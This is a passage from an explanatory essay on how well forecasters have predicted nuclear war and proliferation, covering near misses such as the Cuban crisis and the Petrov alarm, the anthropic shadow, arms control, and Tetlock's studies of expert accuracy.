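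The same caution applies to crediting nuclear weapons with keeping the peace. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times. At that rate, or 2% a year, the chance of 81 years without one is about one in five, even if nuclear weapons prevented nothing.

### Whether the risk stays the same

A constant hazard is convenient but hardly realistic, since the danger was plainly greater during the Cuban crisis than in an ordinary week of the 1990s. When the risk varies, the chance of getting through the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each year. If 1962 carried a risk of 30% and each of the other 80 years a risk of 0.1%, the chance of getting through all 81 was 65%. A constant hazard of about 0.5% a year would produce the same result, but it would be far too low for 1962 and five times too high for every other year.

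So the record limits how high the total risk since 1945 could plausibly have been, but it doesn't show how that risk was distributed over time. It therefore can't show next year's risk, which depends on whether there is another crisis and on the state of the weapons at the time.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to estimate how much the second of these matters. During the 1970s the superpowers moved toward launch on warning, a posture in which leaders fire their missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's can land. They may have fifteen minutes or less to decide. Lundgren estimated that the Cuban crisis carried a 14% chance of nuclear war, and would have carried a 37% chance under launch on warning. The last Cold War crisis he counts was in 1973 and the first known false alarm of this kind was in 1979, so if he is right, the world was lucky that the crises came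 first.

Other changes reduced the danger. U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *A Dog That Didn't Bark* (2020) lists deterrence, diplomacy, the memory of 1939–45, luck and informal rules that the superpowers developed, such as fighting through allies and avoiding direct clashes between their own troops. Arms treaties may also have helped. Most of these rules and treaties came after 1950, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that year's tension was assuming that leaders would not learn.

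### Near misses: Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet alarm of 1983

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers study occasions when one might have started. They disagree about whether a long list of close calls means that the world keeps coming close to nuclear war or that the safeguards work every time.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%, though he had seen the same intelligence and sat in the same meetings.

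Mueller agrees with Bundy. Kennedy told advisers that he would not go to war over "worthless missiles in Turkey", which the Soviet Union wanted removed in exchange for withdrawing its own from Cuba. He had also secretly arranged a way to make the trade publicly if he had to. A Soviet source reported that the leadership had decided not to go to war even if the Americans invaded Cuba. David Welch and James Blight, who worked with transcripts of the White House meetings, put the odds that the Americans would have gone to war at "next to zero", even if the Soviets had held out for an embarrassing deal.

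This is good evidence about what the two leaders wanted, but weaker evidence about what their forces might have done without them. A president's determination to avoid war gives little protection against an officer who decides to fire because he thinks war has begun. During the crisis, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The US Navy also dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer talked him out of it.

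On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had no hard evidence, but the system was new, and it made no sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he said later. Investigators found that sunlight had set off the sensors.

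Lundgren describes two ways to interpret this. Petrov may have been doing his job, which was to judge whether an alarm was real. Or he may have broken the rules by calling the alarm false without technical grounds, in which case the procedure failed and his judgment made up for it. If nine in ten officers would have done the same in his place, the safeguard was sound, but if only one in ten would have, the world was lucky. Even if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, war would not have been certain, because his superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. Lundgren guesses that an uncorrected alarm of this kind had a 30% chance of leading to war.

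The result of his model depends heavily on the choice. He weighted each known or presumed mishap by how easily someone could mistake it for an attack, which gave 100 units of risk for 1945 to 2011. He first guessed that each unit had a 10% chance of producing a mistaken belief in an attack. He counted only one actual mistake, the Petrov alarm, which lowered the figure to 1.4%. Combined with his guesses about what leaders would do next, this gives a 35% chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the Petrov incident, the result is 15%.

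For deliberate war in a crisis, Lundgren averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates to get 21% for the Cuban missile crisis. He then reduced this to 7.5% because neither side took a major military step in that crisis or in the others. He assumed the others were together as dangerous as one more Cuba. He put the risk of nuclear war from crises and mishaps together at 44% for the Cold War, or about 1.3% a year. A second estimate, 61%, accounts for the chance that there could have been more or fewer crises and mishaps, and that a conventional world war could have broken out and turned nuclear.

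Most of the model's inputs are guesses, which is its weakness. When Lundgren halved or doubled seven of them in the directions that favored peace, his 44% estimate fell to 7%. Changing them in the opposite directions raised it to 91%. He insists that the range is "not a license to believe whatever one wishes", but it does mean someone who began with different guesses could reach almost any probability. His model is more useful for showing which facts matter most, such as the Petrov alarm and launch on warning.

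The fact that no mishap has led to nuclear war limits how dangerous the typical one can have been. Alan Phillips, a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, listed twenty American mishaps. He thought the more secretive Soviets had probably had about as many, and speculated that each of the forty might have had a 1% chance of causing war, or even 10%. If the forty were independent, the chance of surviving them all was 67% at 1% each, but only 1.5% at 10% each. So most of them must have been much less dangerous than his higher figure, though a few could have been very dangerous.

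### Luck and skill

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that officials and scholars have too readily treated the absence of nuclear war as proof that governments can control their weapons. In his view, some crises ended well because of events that nobody controlled, or because someone disobeyed. When historians describe such an outcome as good management, they teach later leaders that the same risk is safe to run.

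Rendall, who draws on this work, thinks luck and skill can both be part of the explanation. Passengers credit the pilot and the engineers for a safe landing, but it also involves a little luck, since airliners occasionally crash even when both are good. An airline with an excellent safety record can't count on never having a crash, and he thinks the same is true of deterrence.

The comparison with airlines is limited because airlines know their accident rate from hundreds of millions of flights, some of which crashed. Nuclear deterrence has only one record, 81 years without a nuclear war, so nobody knows how much of that was luck.

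Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who replied to Mueller in Foreign Affairs, argues that there have been enough near misses to show the danger, and asks why the world should go on playing Russian roulette. Mueller grants that fear of the weapons led governments to adopt safer practices, but he mainly argues that Soviet leaders never wanted a major war. They had barely survived the last one and hoped for revolutions abroad instead of conquest. If he is right, the forecasters of deliberate war misjudged Soviet aims. His argument doesn't answer people like Russell, who warned in 1961 that radar operators could mistake birds for an attack.

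### Evidence that only survivors can examine

A more basic objection to drawing comfort from the past is that if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed this form of observation selection in a 2010 paper and called it the "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Half of them suffer a catastrophe, and in those cases there is only one chance in ten that anyone survives. That leaves 500 planets with no catastrophe and 50 with survivors. Historians on the 550 inhabited planets would find a catastrophe in only 9% of their histories, although the true rate was 50%. In general, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*, the share of surviving observers who find one in their past is

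*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This share approaches zero as *Q* does, however large *P* is. The three researchers were mainly concerned with events that could end the human species, such as a very large asteroid impact. They concluded that the geological record may make such events look rarer than they are.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the impossibility of observing one's own extinction does not bias the historical record in this way, because survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver that holds either one bullet in six chambers or none, and spins the cylinder before each pull. After ten pulls he is still alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he had a 16% chance of surviving if the gun was loaded and was certain to survive if it was empty, so he has good reason to think it is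 probably empty. Those who accept the anthropic shadow reply that people can only ask the question if they exist, so they should take their existence as given and not count it as evidence.

The objection is stronger for nuclear war since 1945 than for ancient asteroids, because people were alive before the danger began and wrote down what they expected. A forecaster in 1950 who put the risk of nuclear war at 10% a year was giving the world almost no chance of reaching 2026 without one. That prediction could be proved wrong regardless of who survived to check it.

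Accepting the anthropic shadow in full should make little difference here, because most people would survive many kinds of nuclear war. The table gives the chance that someone alive in 2026 would find no nuclear war in the past, given that this person exists.

| Share of people who would be alive despite a war | Hazard of 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.0002 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
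| 90% | 0.0002 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a war spared 90% of people, the correction for survivorship would be too small to matter. Lundgren considers a much worse case, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and 80% of the world's population dies. The record then hardly separates an annual hazard of 1% from one of 0.1%, but it still gives a hazard of 10% only one chance in a thousand. For a 10% hazard to pass the usual 5% test, a nuclear war would have to leave fewer than four people in a thousand alive. Near misses don't need this correction, because nearly everyone survives to count them.

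## Arms control and the slow spread of nuclear weapons

The risk of nuclear war depends partly on how many governments could start one. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs that might clash, while twenty would form 190. Most pairs have no quarrel, but each new nuclear state adds chances for a crisis. Jensen (2021) points out that even a small risk in each confrontation adds up as confrontations multiply. This helps explain why officials in the 1960s feared proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

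### How many nuclear states forecasters expected

The earliest forecasts of proliferation underestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and guesses about how soon others would get it strongly influenced American policy, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month.

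Later forecasters made the opposite mistake, overestimating how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. Mueller reports that in 1958 American intelligence agencies thought there might be 16 nuclear states by 1968. In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy said that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. As president in 1963, he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963).

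| Forecast | Deadline | Nuclear states expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| American intelligence, 1958 | 1968 | 16 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1960 | 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The last column includes Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb but probably built its first by 1967, and India, which tested a device in 1974. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

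Kennedy's forecasts are harder to grade than they look in the table. A country can have a nuclear "capacity" without having a bomb, and he was close if he meant the word in that sense. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, listed 26 countries that might have been able to build one. His 1963 forecast applied "unless we are successful" in talks on banning nuclear tests. Those talks were partly successful, producing a partial ban five months later.

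After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned President Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" in preventing the spread of the bomb. The committee set no date, but nuclear weapons spread more slowly from then on. Five countries had built them in the 19 years to 1964. Five more did so in the next 62 years, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

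In his preface, Mueller quotes the CIA director, John McCone, as saying that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable". He unfairly omits McCone's condition, given in a later chapter, that this would happen unless the Western alliance became much stronger to meet the threat. Kennedy expected China to dominate Southeast Asia as soon as it had the bomb, and officials in Washington seriously considered bombing China's nuclear plants. Robert Johnson of the State Department had the same evidence as the alarmists but correctly concluded that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter attack, would avoid rash military action, and was "exceedingly unlikely" to use it first unless under serious attack.

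Many forecasters also expected each new nuclear power to set off a chain of others. A chain did follow China's bomb, but it was short and slow. India exploded its first device ten years after China did, and Pakistan then sped up its own program. Mueller jokes that India took 35 years to respond to China's bomb, but he is counting to India's weapons tests of 1998.

### How each restraint was meant to work

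Test bans make it harder to develop better weapons. A government can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, but it needs tests to be confident in a hydrogen bomb or a warhead light enough for a missile. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so the superpowers continued them. A 1996 treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

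The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a plant's records against their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place. They aim to detect if anyone removes enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, while other governments still have time to react.

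The inspectors originally checked only the sites that a government declared, and Iraq built secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed them, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but countries can refuse to sign it. A member can also leave the NPT with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

Alliances reduce countries' need for their own nuclear weapons. If the United States promises to defend South Korea, South Korea has less reason to build a bomb, and the United States can threaten to withdraw the promise if South Korea tries to build one. But an ally may doubt that an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Chicago to defend Seoul.

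Agreements between the superpowers were meant to make each arsenal predictable. A government that doesn't know how many missiles its rival will have in ten years tends to plan for the worst and build more of its own. Ceilings and inspections reduce that uncertainty, but a badly chosen ceiling shifts the competition to whatever it doesn't limit. The first agreement, in 1972, limited the number of missiles but not how many warheads each could carry, so both sides fitted missiles with several. A 1987 treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The START treaty of 1991 and its successors then cut the long-range arsenals.

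The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. Mueller gives treaties little credit for this. In 1991 the United States announced, without a treaty, that it would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. By the time the US Senate approved START in 1992, both sides had already moved to cut further than it required. Negotiations sometimes preserved weapons, because members of Congress who thought a missile useless voted for it as a bargaining chip.

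He compares the Cold War to the rivalry between the United States and British Canada. In 1817 the two sides agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, but they kept building forts along the border for decades. They disarmed after settling most of their disputes in the early 1870s.

The timing supports him, since the deep cuts began when the Cold War was ending. But under the START treaty, inspectors counted warheads on the other side's missiles, while nobody inspected the voluntary withdrawals of 1991. Outsiders still have only rough estimates of how many short-range weapons Russia kept.

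### Why so few countries built the bomb

Forecasters in 1960 mostly asked which countries could build a bomb, but that ability was a poor predictor of which countries did. Of the 26 countries on the National Planning Association's list, only France, China, India and South Africa went on to build one. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also built bombs, though they were not on the list.

Mueller argues that nuclear weapons spread slowly because most governments never wanted them. They are expensive, alarm neighboring countries and have rarely helped their owners in a war. Britain's nuclear weapons did not deter Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Israel's did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking it in 1973. His best example is Canada, which worked on atomic research with Britain and the United States during the Second World War and could have built a bomb afterwards,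 but never seriously considered it. Canada made this choice more than twenty years before the NPT and several years before it had an alliance with a nuclear power, so neither the treaty nor the alliance can explain it.

Countries that started nuclear weapons programs and later gave them up are better evidence about the other explanations, because their leaders at some point wanted the bomb or already had it.

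| Country | How far it got | What mainly stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Years of weapons research | Cost and domestic opposition |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Secret programs | American pressure |
| South Africa | Six bombs | A new president and a receding threat |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | Thousands of Soviet weapons on their soil | Lack of control over them, payment and security promises |
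| Iraq | A large secret program | Defeat in 1991 and inspections |
| Libya | Equipment bought abroad | Sanctions and a deal in 2003 |

South Korea and Taiwan support the argument about alliances. Both faced a dangerous neighbor, and both gave up their nuclear weapons programs when the United States threatened to reduce its protection and nuclear cooperation. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whom Mueller cites, adds that they were vulnerable to such threats because their leaders relied on exports for popular support. But alliances alone do not explain which countries build nuclear weapons, since Britain and France built them as American allies and Sweden gave up its program without belonging to an alliance.

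South Africa fits the low-demand explanation better. President F. W. de Klerk thought the bombs were a waste of money and wanted to end his country's isolation over apartheid. Two officials who took part in the decision to give them up denied that American pressure on the nuclear program had helped, and one said the pressure had delayed South Africa's entry into the NPT.

The case for treaties is harder to test. George Bunn, an American diplomat, estimated in 2002 that 30 to 40 countries would have had nuclear weapons without the NPT. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote that he could think of no country that would have sought or tested the bomb but held back because of the NPT or the 1996 test ban. Japan decided against the bomb before joining the NPT, according to Solingen. Iraq and Libya joined and then used their access to civilian technology to help their secret weapons programs.

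Betts's test is severe, because a treaty may restrain several countries at once. Argentina has less reason to build a bomb if it can see that Brazil isn't building one, and vice versa. The two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before either joined the NPT. This suggests that inspections can help rivals hold back, though both governments had already lost interest in an arms race. Inspections also helped dismantle Iraq's nuclear program from 1991, but only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

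Nuclear deterrence can help explain why nobody has used the bomb since 1945, but it doesn't explain why so few countries have one. If the bomb reliably protects its owner, more governments should want it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz accepted that implication and argued that a gradual spread would make war less likely. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all feared for their survival and seem to have concluded that the bomb would protect them.

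Luck mattered in individual cases. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, and if he had waited a few years, Iraq might have had a bomb by then. Without luck of this kind, there might be eleven or twelve nuclear states today instead of nine, but not thirty, because most of the countries on the old lists never started a weapons program.

Low demand therefore explains most of the gap between the forecast and actual numbers of nuclear states, and American pressure explains why some countries that did want a bomb never got one. Mueller goes further and concludes that the alarm was mostly a waste. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* similarly finds the American response, from alliances to threats of preventive war, out of proportion to a shrinking danger. But the danger may have shrunk partly because of the alliances. Demand was low in countries such as West Germany and Japan while the United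 States was promising to defend them, and nobody has observed their demand without that promise.

### Specialists' forecasts, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts of new nuclear powers from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They classed four people in the first group and eleven in the second as proliferation specialists because those people said they had worked on the subject. The others were well-educated generalists. Each person estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers scored the answers in 2022.

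Each round covered 21 candidates, including one entry for terrorists and other groups within states. Three countries counted as acquiring nuclear weapons in the period: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Because the two rounds overlapped, these three cases produced five positive outcomes among 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years.

The specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the others' was 0.057 (lower is better). The table compares both groups against a formula that gave every country the average rate of change for the period.

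| Years ahead | Specialists | Others | Base rate for every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The formula had an unfair advantage because it used a rate nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The specialists still clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years, mainly by distinguishing between countries. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time.

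Both groups still expected too much proliferation. Their average 25-year forecast was about 6 percentage points above the base rate of 12%, so they expected roughly 50% more changes than occurred. The excess was 4 points for specialists and 6 for the others. The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting specialists to exaggerate the danger more because it made their work look important. Both groups' errors were far smaller than Kennedy's.

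Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting border changes. In 1997 the same 34 people, nine of whom specialized in secession and border disputes, answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would move. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups slightly underestimated how often borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about.

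The study is small, and its results depend on three countries. Its test of the specialists' advantage treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, although most countries appear six times, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The results show that some people could forecast proliferation 25 years ahead in at least one period of history, but not that experts can forecast politics in general.

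The researchers also checked how much the scores depended on luck by asking colleagues which other outcomes had been at least moderately plausible. The only such outcome was Iran getting a nuclear bomb. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 would have slightly increased the specialists' lead.

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The last two columns show their average answers as a constant annual hazard.

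| Within | Specialists | Others | Specialists, per year | Others, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers roughly match a steady risk of about half a percent a year. The others' answers imply a risk that is high for the next decade and then falls, perhaps only because they did not raise their estimates enough for longer periods.

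No nuclear war occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better on the first two questions, but this is only weak evidence that they are better forecasters. A forecast of 11% implied a 0.89 probability of no nuclear war, and a forecast of 18% implied 0.82, a ratio of less than 1.1 to one. If a nuclear war had occurred before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the other group 0.73, where higher scores are worse. The two groups agree about the next 50 and 100 years, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between their forecasts for those periods.

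In the 1997 group, people who expected more proliferation were no more likely than others to expect nuclear war. The group's fear of war depended much more on whether they thought deterrence was fragile. McCone and Kennedy, by contrast, had assumed that more nuclear states would mean more danger of war.

### Wrong forecasts that changed policy

A wrong forecast can still affect what governments do. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarizes research by the historian Matthew Connelly and nine student co-authors on American predictions and simulations of nuclear war. After the first Soviet test, analysts tried to calculate the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to risk a surprise attack. The Korean War caught them off guard in 1950, and they moved the date much closer. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the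 US Air Force, put it eight months away, and he and others talked of attacking first.

The attack never came, and Soviet archives opened after the Cold War contained no plans for one. But the forecast helped justify a huge American military buildup. In 1953 President Eisenhower had three teams of experts present rival strategies, and he largely ruled out preventive war after listening to them for a day. He said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Under Kennedy, officials acted out a crisis over Berlin and found themselves unwilling to fight for the city, and one of them wrote that it was "very hard to get a war started."

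Connelly and his co-authors argue that these exercises taught leaders to avoid provoking the other side. According to the American Historical Association (2012), they also find that the exercises persuaded officials that a nuclear force able to survive a surprise attack was necessary and sufficient. Jensen describes a similar change in Eisenhower, who once said the military could use nuclear weapons like bullets but later rejected plans for their limited use.

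The forecasts also did harm, because war planners used them to compete for money. In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, took charge of the national plan for nuclear war. Its simulations then showed new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers.

A self-defeating warning leads people to prevent what it predicts. Vandenberg's forecast was not one if the Soviet Union had no plan to attack, because the buildup then had no attack to prevent. The war games may have reduced a different danger, an American first strike or a crisis that got out of hand, though forecasts like Vandenberg's had helped to create that danger. Connelly and his co-authors show that imagining a war changed officials' minds, but it is much less clear whether the world was safer than it would have been with better forecasts and fewer weapons.

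### Restraint in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. The treaty was already weak, since inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so their deployed forces could grow quickly without new production.

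The end of the limits will test Mueller's view that arsenals follow political tension and that treaties matter little. If he is right, it should make little difference by itself. Its effect will be hard to isolate, because relations between the United States and Russia are also bad, and both governments are watching China. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020, to at least 600 warheads, and has never accepted a treaty limit on their number.

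Iran is the country most likely to become the tenth nuclear state. IAEA inspectors found that in June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month, and by the end of the year inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. The two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

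Bombing can destroy nuclear plants, but it may also make a government want a bomb more. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret program. The fate of countries that disarmed may also make other governments want a bomb. Ukraine gave up its Soviet weapons in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his program in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him eight years later.

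Many analysts expect an Iranian bomb to make Saudi Arabia and others want one too. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, predicted before 2010 that nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea would each "trigger a cascade of proliferation" among their neighbors. Twenty years after North Korea's first test, neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb. But polls in South Korea now regularly show about 70% support for having one, and the country's restraint still depends heavily on its government's trust in the American promise to defend it.

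## How accurate confident forecasters have been

The proliferation forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022 were a small offshoot of a much larger study of expert prediction. That study is better evidence of how far to trust a confident expert than any famous quotation, because Tetlock collected the forecasts before anyone knew which would fail.

### Tetlock's twenty-year test

In 1984 Tetlock was the youngest member of a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), he noticed that the eminent experts around him made authoritative predictions that contradicted one another, and that counterarguments never changed their minds. The council was also sponsoring research on preventing nuclear war. In *Behavior, society, and nuclear war*, a volume he co-edited for that project, Tetlock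 (1989) acknowledged that much supposed expertise on the subject was only "educated opinion".

Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of forecasts by 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. He asked them about their own specialties and about other subjects. For a typical question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no change, on a scale from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). By 2003 he had 82,361 ratings (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*), or about 27,500 answers at three ratings per question. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

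Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, and with several mechanical rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the scores, on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extension of each case's recent trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extension of the same trend | 0.025 |
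| Experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Experts who relied on one big idea ("hedgehogs") | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past, two versions | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The best human forecasters could explain about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average.

The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. The average Brier score for such forecasts is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.25, the same as for answering 50% to everything. The experts knew something, since the events happened more often than not, but their overconfidence canceled the benefit. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's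 later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not.

How forecasters reasoned made a significant difference to their accuracy, while their education, experience, political leaning and access to classified information did not. Tetlock divided them into foxes and hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe hedgehogs as people who applied one analytical tool to many subjects and often called events "certain" or "impossible". Foxes used several tools and more often said "however". Hedgehogs did even worse in their own specialties than outside them, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material to defend their theory.

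A hedgehog's big idea can be pessimistic or optimistic. Tetlock mentions the environmental "doomster" who expects an apocalypse and the "boomster" who expects abundance. Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon, who bet against each other on metal prices, could both count as hedgehogs.

When Tetlock asked participants to think through several scenarios before forecasting, foxes took too many unlikely ones seriously and their scores fell. Some gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theory, and their scores stayed the same. A detailed story like Roberto Vacca's account of New York's collapse may therefore mislead open-minded readers more than stubborn ones.

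### Whether experts did no better than chance

Many people know Tetlock's study only for the claim that experts are no better than chimps. The publisher's description of Gardner's *Future Babble* says that Tetlock proved the average expert "no more accurate than a flipped coin". During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited the findings as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the European Union.

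Tetlock and colleagues deny that the study showed experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. They say it found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates for things like economic indicators and changes of leader. In the scores above, experts did beat random guessing, though by a small margin. A coin flip is also the wrong comparison, because a random guess among three outcomes is right only a third of the time.

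The average also combines foxes, who draw on many ideas and did better than random guessing, with hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea and did worse. Tschoegl and Armstrong judge the forecasters more harshly, stressing that when the three possible outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse", forecasters frequently did worse than someone who called each equally likely.

In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock's study understates what experts know. Tetlock avoided questions that participants would find too easy, so he mostly left out matters on which experts agree. A specialist who knew that Iceland would not build a nuclear bomb got no credit for it. Caplan concludes that experts are overconfident about controversial questions but not necessarily about their field's core findings. This is a reasonable defense of experts in general, but not of those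 who predicted collapse, because the date of peak oil and the odds of nuclear war were controversial.

A more important limit for judging collapse forecasts is that most of the study's questions covered one to five years, while Hubbert and Russell looked decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the main study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. Longer forecasts are usually harder, though forecasters showed some skill at 25 years in the small follow-up on nuclear proliferation.

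### How forecasters explain a miss

Tetlock also recorded what experts said when their forecasts failed. In 1988, for example, he asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* summarizes a 1999 article in which he reported that experts who were at least 80% sure of their forecasts were right only 45% of the time. Yet experts who were wrong kept nearly as much faith in their theories as those who were right. Some said they had been almost right, because the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism. Experts whose forecasts came true rarely said they had almost been wrong.

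*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two standard defenses of a failed forecast, that the event nearly happened and that it will still happen later. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock's 2005 book, adds a third. Some supporters of the 2003 invasion admitted overestimating Iraq's weapons but said they had made "the right mistake", because underestimating them would have been worse.

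In February 2006 a contributor to The Oil Drum, a website where many peak-oil writers published, told an Australian Senate inquiry that a fall in world oil production would be "self-evident by 2010". He reviewed his record in Resilience's *Looking in the rear view mirror* (2011) and admitted that no such fall had occurred, although he had thought he was being conservative. He explained his error more specifically than most failed forecasters do. High prices had led companies to develop marginal fields, and output from old fields was declining more slowly than he had assumed.

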